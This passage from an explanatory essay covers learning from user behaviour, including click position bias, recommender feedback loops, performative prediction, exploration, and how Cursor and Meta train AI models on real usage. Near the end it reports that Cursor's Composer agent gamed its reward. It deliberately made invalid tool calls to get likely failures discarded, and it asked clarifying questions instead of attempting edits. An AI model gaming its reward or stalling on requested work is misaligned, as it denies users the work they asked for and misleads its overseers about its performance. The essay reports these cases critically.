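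Users can also get what they wanted without clicking. Someone who asks for the tallest mountain in New York may read the answer in a search result's extract and leave. Others find a good page and ignore the rest of the list, including other relevant results. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) accounts for this by adding a correction for the whole query to the one for each position.

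Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, questions whether position bias is a bias at all. If the engine is usually right, starting at the top and stopping early is a sensible way to save time. In Ma's mathematical model, the user spends a little effort inspecting each result and learns from it how good the rest of the page is likely to be. A user who stops after the first result may have planned to look no further, may have found something excellent, or may have found something so poor that the rest of the page didn't seem worth the effort. The log looks the same in all three cases, unless it also records something like a purchase. In this model, a mediocre first result keeps users reading, whereas in the usual models a better result can only make them more likely to stop.

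The stopping point therefore contains information about relevance that the examination model leaves out. Ma used stopping points in Baidu's search logs to train a ranking, which agreed more closely with expert judgements than rankings trained on clicks from the same logs.

### Tests on real users

Inverse propensity weighting performs very well in simulations. Joachims and colleagues generated artificial clicks from web pages that people had graded for relevance. As they added clicks, the weighted method approached the quality of a ranking trained on all the grades, while the unweighted method barely improved. This supports the mathematics, but apart from some random mistakes, the simulated users behaved exactly as the examination model assumes.

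Their live test is more informative. They trained a ranking on 21 days of clicks from the search engine for scientific articles, then merged pairs of rankings and counted the clicks on each, as in the Striver test. The weighted ranking beat the engine's existing hand-tuned one on 87 queries and lost on 48. It beat a ranking trained on the same clicks without weights on 95 queries and lost on 60. Both differences are statistically significant. However, the engine was small and specialised, with a simple ranking, and the researchers had measured its propensities with random swaps.

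Correcting for position was much less successful in the largest public test. In 2022, Lixin Zou and colleagues released a log of 1.2 billion searches on Baidu, along with expert grades for nearly 400,000 pairs of queries and pages. They tried four correction methods, and none did significantly better overall than training on raw clicks.

There were reasons to doubt that result. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) found that putting the graded pages in random order scored higher than every method in the original comparison. They also found that more than 20% of the documents in the log were placeholders, such as an item listing what other people had searched for. The original test of inverse propensity weighting had used position effects copied from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's users.

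So they replaced the placeholders with proper estimates of the position effects and ran the comparison again. Four estimation methods gave similar results, all showing a strong bias towards the top of the page. The corrected models also predicted clicks better than the uncorrected ones, as one would expect if the correction had captured something real about how people behave.

The expert grades showed no such clear improvement. Each score in the table adds up the experts' grades for the top ten results, with more weight on higher positions. "Small model" means a small neural network that re-ranks pages using text features prepared in advance, and "language model" means a larger network that learned to process the text during the same training.

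| Model and training method | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, one page at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Small model, whole lists | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Language model, one page at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Language model, whole lists | 8.48 | 7.45 |

For the small model, the choice between learning from single pages and learning from whole lists mattered more than correcting for position. Correcting by weighting made the language model considerably worse. When the language model learned from one page at a time, another correction, the two-tower design, raised its score from 7.25 to 7.46, but this was still well below its score when it learned from whole lists with raw clicks.

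More surprisingly, BM25, a decades-old formula that matches words, scored 9.54 and beat every model trained on clicks, including those that had the BM25 score as an input. Those models could have reproduced BM25's ranking exactly, but training on clicks led to a worse one.

Hager and colleagues thought it plausible that the test measured something the models couldn't learn from clicks. The models learned from the top ten results, nearly all of which Baidu already considered good, but the experts also graded pages from much further down, among the top 1,000 candidates. Word matching is good at rejecting pages on the wrong subject, while a model trained only on decent results has seen few such pages in training. Also, only about 13% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. Users and experts may also want different things, because experts don't know what a user is in the middle of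 doing. Hager and colleagues thought it unlikely that the log lacked position bias or the variation needed to measure it, since their four estimates agreed.

The BM25 result suggests that the mismatch between training and test explains much of the Baidu result, so Baidu's data are weak evidence that position correction fails in general. They are stronger evidence that predicting clicks more accurately doesn't guarantee a ranking that experts prefer. The scientific search engine's success is consistent with this because that test measured success by clicks.

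Results from another Chinese search engine, Sogou, suggest that Baidu's data set may not be the only problem. When Yu and colleagues compared clicks with language models' labels, they also tested several corrections on 18 days of Sogou's logs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the top ten, raw clicks scored 0.867 and a standard position correction scored 0.866. Methods designed for logs from an engine that already ranks well did somewhat better. One of them raised the score for the first result alone from 0.699 to 0.725, but barely changed the score for the top ten.

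### When the existing ranking is already good

A good ranking makes it hard to separate the effect of position on clicks from the effect of relevance. If a search engine usually puts its best pages first, the first position gets many clicks both because people look there and because the pages there are better. A method that estimates position effects from these clicks may attribute too many of them to position, and then discount clicks that were due to the top pages' relevance.

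Hager and colleagues showed in 2025 that the quality of the old ranking doesn't affect the estimates if the click model describes users perfectly and the log contains enough variation. The estimates go wrong when the model's errors are correlated with position. In one of their simulations, the old ranking used 136 facts about each page, but the new model was given only 100 of them. The old ranking put some pages at the top because of the missing facts, so the new model attributed those pages' clicks to their position. Engineers often face the same problem, because past rankings may reflect undocumented business rules.

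The researchers correct for this by giving more weight to examples where a page appeared in a position in which the engine rarely showed it. In their simulations, this removed most of the old ranking's influence if the order had varied at least a little, but had no effect if the order had never varied. It also couldn't fix errors that came from the model itself.

Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, point out that existing methods mainly correct for position and can't measure how much bias is left. Their method estimates how much information about the sources of bias has leaked into the relevance scores, and penalises the model for this leakage during training. They report better rankings on standard benchmarks, particularly where position bias and trust bias interact strongly. Such tests have usually relied on simulated clicks,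 so the Baidu results are a reason to wait for evidence from real users.

Some engineers prefer not to train on clicks. *Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data* (2026), a paper on sponsored results in online shopping, argues that models trained on clicks learn to copy the existing ranking. It proposes training on a language model's labels instead, because they don't depend on where a product appeared.

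Better rankings may also give engineers less to learn from. In Ma's model, a more accurate engine gives people more reason to trust the first result, and that result is more often good enough to end the search. Both effects concentrate attention at the top, so the log contains less about the pages below. Even in a simulation where the ranking was only modestly accurate, users never looked at the page most likely to suit them in 26% of searches. With enough searches, weighting can correct for how rarely people examine a page. But if nobody examines a page, its propensity is zero and it has no clicks to weight, so the engine can learn its value from clicks only by showing it more prominently.

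## How early users' choices shape what later users see

A search engine that ranks pages by clicks also influences which pages get the next clicks. If a page happens to get many clicks from its first few users, it moves up and gets more clicks as a result. Later users sometimes undo this early advantage and sometimes make it permanent. A model with two search results is enough to show what determines whether the advantage lasts.

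### A lead of one click

Suppose results A and B are equally good. The engine puts whichever has more clicks on top, and each user clicks one result. Because of position bias, the top result gets 70% of the clicks. The first user clicks A. While A is ahead, each new user has a 70% chance of extending its lead by one click and a 30% chance of cutting it by one.

Let *h* be the chance that B ever catches up from one click behind. The next user may click B, which levels the score straight away. Otherwise B falls two behind and has to make up one click twice, which has a chance of *h*². So:

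*h* = 0.3 + 0.7*h*²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.3/0.7. The smaller one is correct here because A's lead tends to grow, so *h* is about 43%. The result that gets the first click therefore has a 57% chance of never being caught. From five clicks behind, B's chance of catching up is *h*⁵, or about 1.4%. The first few clicks matter far more than later ones, so anyone trying to manipulate a ranking would have more effect by clicking early.

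If B does catch up, the process repeats until one of them takes a permanent lead. That one ends up with about 70% of all clicks, so someone who saw only the totals would think that users preferred it by more than two to one.

Now suppose A is worse than B and gets only 55% of clicks when it is on top. A one-click lead for A then becomes permanent with probability 1 − 0.45/0.55, or 18%. If the top position helps B as much as it helps A, B gets about 82% of clicks when it is on top, so its leads are much more likely to last. With ties broken at random, A, the worse result, ends up permanently on top about 12% of the time.

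If A got less than half the clicks even when it was on top, its lead would tend to shrink and B would be certain to catch up. Early luck can therefore keep a somewhat worse result on top, but not a much worse one.

Two changes to the engine would help B. First, the engine could discard old clicks, as Google's Navboost does after 13 months. If it counted only the latest 100 clicks, A would average 55 while on top and would soon drop below 50 by chance, whereas B, once ahead, would almost never lose the lead. Second, the engine could give more weight to clicks on lower results. In this model the second place has 3/7 of the propensity of the first, so out of 100 searches with A on top, B's 45 clicks would count as 105 against A's 55.

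### The same songs in eight separate markets

On a real website, nobody can rerun history to find out whether the most popular item got there by luck. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built Music Lab, a website that ran several histories at once. The 14,341 participants, who came mostly from a website popular with American teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked.

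The software assigned each participant at random to one of nine groups. In the independent group, people saw only the names of the bands and songs, so their downloads measured each song's appeal. The other eight groups were separate "worlds", in which people also saw how many times earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with no downloads.

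Each world had about 700 people, and the independent group had about 1,400. The researchers repeatedly split the independent group in half at random to see how much two groups of 700 would differ by chance. This mattered because download counts were small, averaging about 20 per song in each world in the second of the two experiments.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid, in a different random order for each person. In the second, they appeared in a single column, and in the eight worlds the software sorted them by downloads. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the main figures for those worlds. The Gini coefficient in the last row measures inequality, from 0 if every song gets the same number of downloads to close to 1 if a single song gets them all.

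| | Random order | Sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listening to the most popular song | About 20% | Almost 50% |
| Chance of listening to a song of middling popularity | About 7% | About 5% |
| Gini coefficient in the eight worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in each of the eight worlds than in the independent group. In the sorted experiment, the independent group's Gini coefficient was only 0.19. Every sorted world was also more unequal than every unsorted one. Salganik and Watts compare the difference between the two experiments to the difference in income inequality between France and Nigeria.

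The songs' success also became harder to predict. The researchers measured this as the difference between a song's share of downloads in two worlds, averaged over all songs and all pairs of worlds. The average was significantly higher than for random halves of the independent group. It was also about 50% higher in the sorted experiment than in the unsorted one, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* ≈ 0.06).

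Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. This roughly matches the two-result model, in which a lucky start can protect only a result that is fairly close to its rivals. Songs' average ranks across the eight worlds were also very similar in the two experiments, with a correlation of 0.93. Averaging over many histories therefore recovers much of what people like, but a real website can't do this because it has only one history.

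Music Lab is strong evidence that early choices can change which items succeed, because it randomly assigned people to worlds that couldn't affect each other. It is less informative about how much of the effect comes from ranking, because people in the sorted worlds saw the download counts as well as the order. The experiment never tested a sorted list with the counts hidden, which is closer to what a search engine shows. Salganik and colleagues expect social influence to be stronger in real markets, because those also have advertising, critics and friends who share opinions.

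Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted experiment with 2,930 people who were older, more international and fond of somewhat different songs. Inequality in the two new worlds was about the same as before, but success seemed less unpredictable. The researchers suspected that this was because people listened to an average of 7.2 songs each, compared with 3.5 in the earlier sorted worlds. When people try more songs, a good one is less likely to go unnoticed.

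### Recommenders trained on their own results

Music Lab's software only counted downloads, whereas a modern recommender learns from people's choices, many of which were responses to its own recommendations. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated what happens when such a system keeps retraining on those choices.

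Their simulated communities had 100 users each, with ten new items arriving every round. Each user had fixed tastes and chose one item per round, based on how appealing it looked and how high the system had ranked it. An item in tenth place had to look about six times as appealing as the one in first to be chosen over it. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with two benchmarks, one that recommended items at random and an ideal one that had access to everyone's true tastes. One of the four ranked items by popularity. Another used matrix factorisation, which uses patterns in who chose what to describe each user and item with a short list of numbers.

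To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the one the system considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two users have each watched ten films and four are the same, the result is 4/16, or 0.25. Some overlap is good because people with similar tastes should often choose the same things. The researchers therefore looked at how far the overlap exceeded what it would be under ideal recommendations.

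When the recommenders trained only once, users' behaviour became slightly too similar, then gradually returned to the ideal level of similarity. When they retrained every round, the excess similarity kept growing, and users were no better off. This happened with all four recommenders. The users who got less value from their choices were generally those whose behaviour had become most like their neighbours'.

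Researchers call such a loss of variety between users homogenisation. It differs from popularity bias, the tendency of recommenders to favour already popular items. In the simulation, matrix factorisation and a method that matched items by their attributes homogenised users about equally, but matrix factorisation concentrated choices on fewer items. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (2025) attributes popularity bias to recommenders that don't correct for propensity. Chaney and colleagues found in a preliminary test that weighting the data could make users both better off and less alike.

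In a simulation, researchers know what every user really likes, which no company does, but they have to assume how users behave. Chaney and colleagues assumed that users never changed their tastes, never chose the same item twice and always picked something, however poor the selection. The results held under other assumptions about the effect of rank. The simulation shows only that retraining can produce homogenisation, not how large the effect is on a real service, where there are millions of users and engineers may already be correcting for it.

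### Where repeated retraining leads

Repeated retraining may stabilise rather than make matters worse with every round. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out conditions under which it does. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome.

Suppose a video service predicts what share of users will watch a video, and displays videos with higher predictions more prominently. If it predicts a share *p*, the share who watch is 0.6 + 0.2*p*. The numbers are invented, but the example follows the paper's example of a biased coin. The service starts by predicting 50%, and 70% watch. It retrains and predicts 70%, and 74% watch. The next prediction is 74%, and 74.8% watch. The predictions approach 75%, because when the service predicts 75%, exactly 75% watch.

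A model is at a stable point when it is already the best possible fit to the data that result from using it. Retraining it on those data gives the same model back. If *D*(*θ*) is the data that result from using model *θ*, then *θ* is stable when no other model has a lower average loss (the penalty for wrong predictions) on *D*(*θ*).

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a single stable point if the data don't change too much in response to the model. After any two models are retrained, each on the data it produces, they are at most *εβ*/*γ* times as far apart as before. Here *ε* measures how much the data can change when the model changes a little, *β* measures how fast the slope of the loss can change, and *γ* is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. If *εβ*/*γ* is below 1, every round brings the models closer together, and they all converge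 to the same model. In the video example it is 0.2, so each round removes four-fifths of the remaining error.

Without such a condition, retraining may never settle. Suppose a traffic app predicts whether a road will be jammed, and all drivers avoid the road if it predicts a jam and take it if it doesn't. The drivers' response makes each prediction false, so retraining on the outcome makes the app alternate between the two predictions forever.

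A stable prediction may not be the best one available. If the video service predicted 83% instead of 75%, about 77% of users would watch. The prediction would be wrong by almost seven percentage points, yet its average squared error over individual users would be slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188). This is because the higher prediction leads more people to watch, and individual choices are easier to predict when more people make the same one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss on the data that result from its own use. They proved that stable and optimal models are close together when changing the model changes the data only slightly and the loss meets certain mathematical conditions.

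Both definitions concern the accuracy of predictions, not whether the video was worth watching. A model can therefore count as "optimal" even if it reduces its errors by making people more predictable. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that research in this area has mostly studied when algorithms reach stability, which is easier to guarantee than a good outcome.

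In the two-result model, a stable point can leave the worse result on top. If the engine ranks that result first and predicts that it will get most of the clicks, the prediction is correct, because it gets 55%. The same prediction about the better result would also be correct if that result were on top. Both outcomes are therefore stable, and early luck decides which one occurs. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee of a single stable point doesn't apply, because a tiny change in the scores can swap the results and abruptly change which one gets most of the clicks.

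Their theory also assumes that the data depend only on the current model, whereas click counts build up over time. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) extended it to cases where people's responses also depend on their existing state. They found conditions under which retraining still settles on a model close to an optimal one.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. Hardt, who also worked on the 2020 paper, proved that retraining can recover quality even when the system's own influence is much stronger. In a simple case, 10% of a page's new score comes from its quality and 90% from its current score:

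new score = 0.1 × quality + 0.9 × current score

Suppose page A has a quality of 0.4 and a score of 0.8, and page B has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.2. After one round, the scores are 0.76 and 0.24. B overtakes A after 14 rounds, and the scores settle at 0.4 and 0.6, matching the pages' quality. A system that retrains every five hours, like Cursor's coding agent, would complete 14 rounds in three days. A system that gets a new model every three months would take three and a half years.

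If the system's influence were even stronger, the scores could grow without limit. Hardt showed that engineers can prevent this by penalising large scores in training or rescaling them after each round. The scores then stay in the right proportions, which is enough for ranking.

Hardt's example and the two-result model reach seemingly contradictory conclusions because they make different assumptions about influence. In Hardt's example, the benefit a page gets from its score shrinks as the score falls. In the two-result model, the leading result gets the full benefit of first place even when it is ahead by a single click. Real rankings have similar jumps in benefit, though differences between users and queries may smooth them out.

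Hardt's result also requires every page to keep some exposure, and the ranking is guaranteed to match quality only if the system's influence is equally strong for all pages. If B carried over 80% of its score each round instead of 90%, and everything else stayed the same, its score would settle at 0.3 and A would stay ahead permanently.

### Showing things that don't look best

Retraining can't help a page that nobody sees. The remedy is exploration, which means showing some items that don't currently look best to learn how good they are. Computer scientists study the choice between exploring and relying on existing knowledge as a "bandit" problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler facing a row of these machines has to decide whether to keep playing the one that has paid best so far or try another.

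Under a simple rule called epsilon-greedy, a system shows the item with the best record so far most of the time and something else in a small, fixed share of cases. Suppose a news app has room for one story at the top of its screen. Story A gets clicks from 10% of the people who see it there, and story B is new. The app shows the story with the better record to 90% of users and the other to 10%, so 1,000 of the first 10,000 users see B.

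- If 5% of people who see B click on it, those 1,000 users click 50 times instead of the 100 they would have clicked on A. The trial has cost 50 clicks.
- If 15% of them click, the app switches to B. The next 10,000 users click about 1,450 times, compared with 1,000 if the app had never tried B.

When B is worse, the users who see it are worse off, while the benefits of a successful trial go mainly to later users. People who use the app every day probably benefit overall, because they gain from trials on others, but someone who opens it once may see the worse option and get nothing in return. The right amount of exploration also depends on how long the knowledge stays useful, which may be a day for a news story.

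Exploring at a fixed rate becomes wasteful once it is clear which items are best. Better rules explore less as evidence builds up and concentrate on items whose quality is still uncertain. New items need the most exploration because they have no record, which engineers call the cold-start problem.

Exploration also requires a sensible way of counting clicks. Suppose the worse of two results is on top and the engine swaps them in 10% of searches. The worse result gets 55% of the clicks when it is on top and about 18% when it is swapped, or 51% overall. If the engine still ranks by total clicks, the worse result tends to keep its lead. But if the engine compares how often people click each result when it is on top, the difference between 55% for the worse result and 82% for the better one becomes clear after about a hundred swaps.

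Platforms sometimes explore by accident. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran for about a week in 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and they should go to bed. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m., stopping for each user once they had received one. About 18% of these users received a clip, compared with 2% of the others.

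The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think this happened because the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. It had rarely shown them any, so it had little evidence that they would like it. The campaign provided that evidence, and the recommender then showed them more.

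Because the platform chose the users at random, the campaign very probably caused the increase. How it did so is less certain, since some viewers may have become more interested in celebrities. Either way, what the system learned from exploring depended on what it measured, so it got better at keeping people watching even though the campaign was meant to get them to sleep.

### Evidence from live platforms

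Recent improvements to Netflix's recommender spread viewing beyond the same few hits, contrary to what the simulations and Music Lab might suggest. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed an experiment on more than 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation algorithms as they were at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during that time.

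In the group with the improvements, recommendations moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly towards moderately popular ones, while the least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. The researchers measured concentration by squaring each title's share and adding up the squares, which gives 1 if a single title has the entire share. By this measure, concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for what people played. Viewing hours rose by 0.37%, so subscribers weren't rejecting the less popular titles.

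Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which a recommender falls back on hits when it can't predict what else a user would like. Better algorithms learn more from the same data, so they do this less often. Moderately popular titles benefit most because they have enough viewers to learn from, while the most obscure titles still have too few. Earlier experiments they review also found that personalised recommendations can spread consumption more widely than unpersonalised ones.

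During the project, all six researchers worked at Netflix, which has an interest in the conclusion, but the experiment was very large and randomised. Its main limitation is that it compared newer algorithms with slightly older ones, and both learned from what viewers did. It shows that a better recommender can weaken popularity bias, but not how much bias the feedback loop had already created or whether individual viewers were becoming more alike.

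Ordinary experiments on live platforms are badly suited to answering those questions when feedback is pooled. Netflix and the Chinese platform assigned individual users to groups. If one group's behaviour changes a model that also serves the other group, the effect reaches both, and comparing them will miss part of it. Music Lab avoided this by keeping its worlds separate. A company could do the same by running several copies of its recommender, each trained only on data from the users it serves, but every copy would have less data.

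## How chatbots and coding assistants learn from use

A search engine that lists ten links learns something about each page from users' clicks. An AI search tool instead writes a single answer, which may involve splitting the question into several searches, fetching pages for each one and summarising them. When a user dislikes the answer, any of those steps could be at fault. Suppose Ben asks such a tool about the Norton pub and it describes the one in Rochester. The engineers can't tell from his complaint whether the tool fetched the wrong page or summarised the right one badly. With a list of links, his click would at least have shown which page he wanted.

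Links inside the answer don't make up for this. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that users seldom click the links in a chatbot's answer, and that the clicks they do make are hard to interpret. Someone might open a source because it looks interesting or because they doubt the answer. If people ask chatbots instead of browsing lists of search results, Google will also have fewer clicks to train its rankings on, including the ranking used to find pages for Gemini.

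### What replaces the click

An early system from Baidu kept the old signals and added new ones. Jiang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *The Real, the Better*, describe how the company put a language model's answer at the top of its search results and counted page views, clicks, likes and dislikes. After compressing the counts so that very popular queries didn't dominate, they combined them into one reward:

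reward = (likes − dislikes) / (page views + clicks)

Dividing by page views corrects for exposure, since an answer seen by a million people collects more likes than one seen by a hundred. Clicks are also in the denominator, which is odd because the researchers list them among the positive signs. If two answers have the same page views and the same surplus of likes, the one with more clicks scores lower.

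Other systems rely on what users do with the text. Each of these actions has an obvious reading and at least one other:

| What the user does | Usual reading | Other possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a suggestion | It was right | It was close enough to fix by hand |
| Leaves an edit in place | The code is good | Nobody has checked it yet |
| Asks for another answer | The first was poor | The user wants a choice |
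| Corrects or complains | The answer was wrong | The user has thought of a new requirement |
| Keeps chatting | The answer was engaging | The answer didn't solve the problem |
| Gives a thumbs-up | The answer was good | The user is being polite |

Even a simple signal, such as whether a programmer accepted a suggestion, requires an arbitrary rule. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's training method. If the programmer presses the Tab key, the software records that they accepted the suggestion. If they do anything else, or do nothing for ten seconds, it records a rejection. The software therefore records a good suggestion as rejected if the programmer takes eleven seconds to read it.

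Ratings are clearer, but Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of users rate a chatbot's responses. They therefore looked for signals that users give without trying. They had 59 paid workers question chatbots about topics from Wikipedia while software recorded their mouse movements and, through a webcam, roughly where they were looking. In part of the study, each worker saw two responses side by side and said which was better.

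Models that used only the text predicted these choices about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding mouse data and eye data from a webcam raised this to 64%. People tended to spend longer on a response they liked and to read more of it. The mouse data was more informative than the webcam data, mainly because people have to scroll through a long response, so the pointer follows their reading.

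Chang and colleagues then trained eight small language models on the predicted preferences, and another language model scored the responses on a ten-point scale. Training on predictions from text alone raised the scores by 0.12 points, and training on predictions that also used mouse data raised them by 0.35. An accuracy of 64% is still low, and the workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic, which ordinary users don't have to do. But nearly every website can record mouse movements, and the researchers worry that companies will do so without consent.

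### Learning from single ratings

Preference tuning trains a language model to make well-rated responses more likely and badly rated ones less likely. The best-known methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), need two responses to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better, but a user who presses thumbs-up has usually seen only one response. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each response.

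KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to some reference point. KTO does something similar with probabilities. It keeps a copy of the model from before the tuning, and for each response *y* to a prompt *x* it computes:

*r* = log(probability of *y* in the tuned model / probability of *y* in the original model)

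If tuning has made the response more likely, *r* is positive. The reference point, *z*₀, is the average of *r* over the responses that the tuned model would itself write, so it measures how far the whole model has moved. A rated response then has a value, *v*:

- if users rated it good: *v* = λ_D σ(β(*r* − *z*₀))
- if users rated it bad: *v* = λ_U σ(β(*z*₀ − *r*))

The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when *t* is 0. The constant β sets how steeply the value changes, and the two λs set the weights given to good and bad ratings. Training minimises the average of λ − *v*, using the λ that matches each response's rating.

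Suppose that both λs and β are 1, which keeps the arithmetic simple (β is more usually 0.1). Suppose also that tuning has made a response four times as likely, so *r* is 1.39, and that *z*₀ is 0.39. Then *r* − *z*₀ is 1. If the user gave a thumbs-up, the value is σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.27. If the user gave a thumbs-down, the value is σ(−1), or 0.27, and the loss is 0.73, so training pushes the response's probability back down.

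The reference point discourages crude solutions. Suppose users liked one short answer. A model that made all short answers more likely would raise *r*, but it would also raise *z*₀ and gain little. It gains more by learning what distinguishes the approved answer. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed *z*₀, scores on a test of mathematical word problems fell by four points.

The shape of σ also limits the damage from careless ratings. Responses affect training most when *r* is close to *z*₀. In the example with β at 1, a response six units away has about a hundredth of the effect of one at *z*₀. KTO therefore gives little weight to a thumbs-up on a response that training has made very unlikely, which may well be a slip. It would also give little weight to a correct rating that was unusually hard to learn from.

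Users give good and bad ratings in unequal numbers, and engineers can adjust the λs to compensate. Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the good examples for one model, gave each remaining one about 13 times the weight of a bad one, and still got better results than DPO did with complete pairs. In another test, DPO scored 40.0 and KTO 53.5 on the same mathematical problems. KTO scored 50.0 when trained on only one response per prompt, and so no pairs. The method worked best when good ratings counted for slightly more than bad ones overall, although Kahneman and Tversky had found that people mind losses more than they enjoy gains.

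Ratings pooled from many users often conflict. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. With β at 1, the best possible DPO model is still more likely to write B than A if the original model was more than 1.5 times as likely to write B. KTO shifts probability towards A, the majority's choice, if its two λs are equal.

These results show that a model can learn from ratings that don't come in pairs. They are weaker evidence about learning from the public's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the researchers made most of their "good" and "bad" labels by splitting up pairs from existing research data. The λs can correct for a shortage of positive ratings, but not for the missing opinions of users who never rate anything.

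### Code that users keep

Cursor avoids the shortage of ratings because programmers respond to its suggestions as they work. Jackson and colleagues contrast how they trained Cursor's Tab model with the method they believe GitHub Copilot used in 2022. A separate small model scored each Copilot suggestion from 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the Tab model itself to stop producing bad suggestions.

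Cursor used a policy gradient method, a form of learning by trial and error. The model's choices are partly random, and training makes the choices that earned a high reward more likely. The method requires data from the version of the model that engineers are about to update. After each update, the old acceptances and rejections come from a version no longer in use, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' responses to it before updating again. This is why Cursor built a two-hour cycle in which users' ordinary work is part of the training.

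The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If they had previously accepted 25 out of 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 out of 79. The benefit is mostly fewer interruptions, since rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to 54.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands to complete whole tasks. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), most of its reinforcement learning takes place in simulated coding sessions, which reward correct code and good style and penalise habits such as leaving to-do list items unfinished. The person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate than the computer. Real requests are also vague, so the person who wrote the request is the best judge of the result. In a benchmark that Cursor built from its own engineers' work, the typical request is 390 characters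 long, compared with at least 1,185 in the public benchmarks it examined.

In March 2026, Cursor described a second way of training Composer, using its interactions with real users. Software in the editor records how people respond to the agent's work, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from these sessions into rewards. It then adjusts the model, runs tests to check that nothing has become noticeably worse, and releases the new version. The whole cycle takes about five hours. The rewards are noisy, so each update needs a very large batch of sessions.

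Jackson and colleagues report three results from A/B tests, which compare users of a new version with users of the old one:

- Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often.
- Users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.
- Response delays fell by 10.3%.

They give no starting levels or margins of error. If the second figure is a relative change and 10% of messages had expressed dissatisfaction, that share would have fallen to about 9.7%. This is a small improvement, but a company that can release several versions a day could add up many such gains. The first two measures also resemble what the training rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent review would be.

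Composer twice learned to raise its reward in ways Cursor didn't want. The first case involved tool calls, the commands the agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any session with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded session couldn't earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

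In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some questions are useful, but the reward never favoured a risky edit over another question, so the share of responses with edits dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

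As with the Tab model, doing nothing was safer than a likely failure. Tab was designed this way because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none. But a programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug wants an attempt, or at least an honest report of failure.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain with real users than in a simulation, because people who need working code will object. That is plausible for broken tool calls, which users would notice. It is less convincing for the questions, since any objections weren't enough to reverse the trend before Cursor's staff stepped in. They also expect feedback to change as agents take on longer jobs. Composer now gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit. A user who returns after several hours will react less often but will judge a finished piece of work.

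### Meta's chat characters

Developers rely more on user behaviour to improve entertainment chatbots than coding agents, because conversation has no test like running code to see whether it works. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, which it measured as breadth (how regularly people use the characters) and depth (how much they use them, counting only those who use them at all).

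Meta released eight versions after the public launch in July 2024. It compared each with its predecessor for a week, typically giving each to 10% of users. Seven of the eight increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Because users were assigned at random, this is good evidence that the new versions caused people to chat more, but not that people were better off as a result. The extra late-night viewing on the Chinese video platform wasn't evidence that users were better off either.

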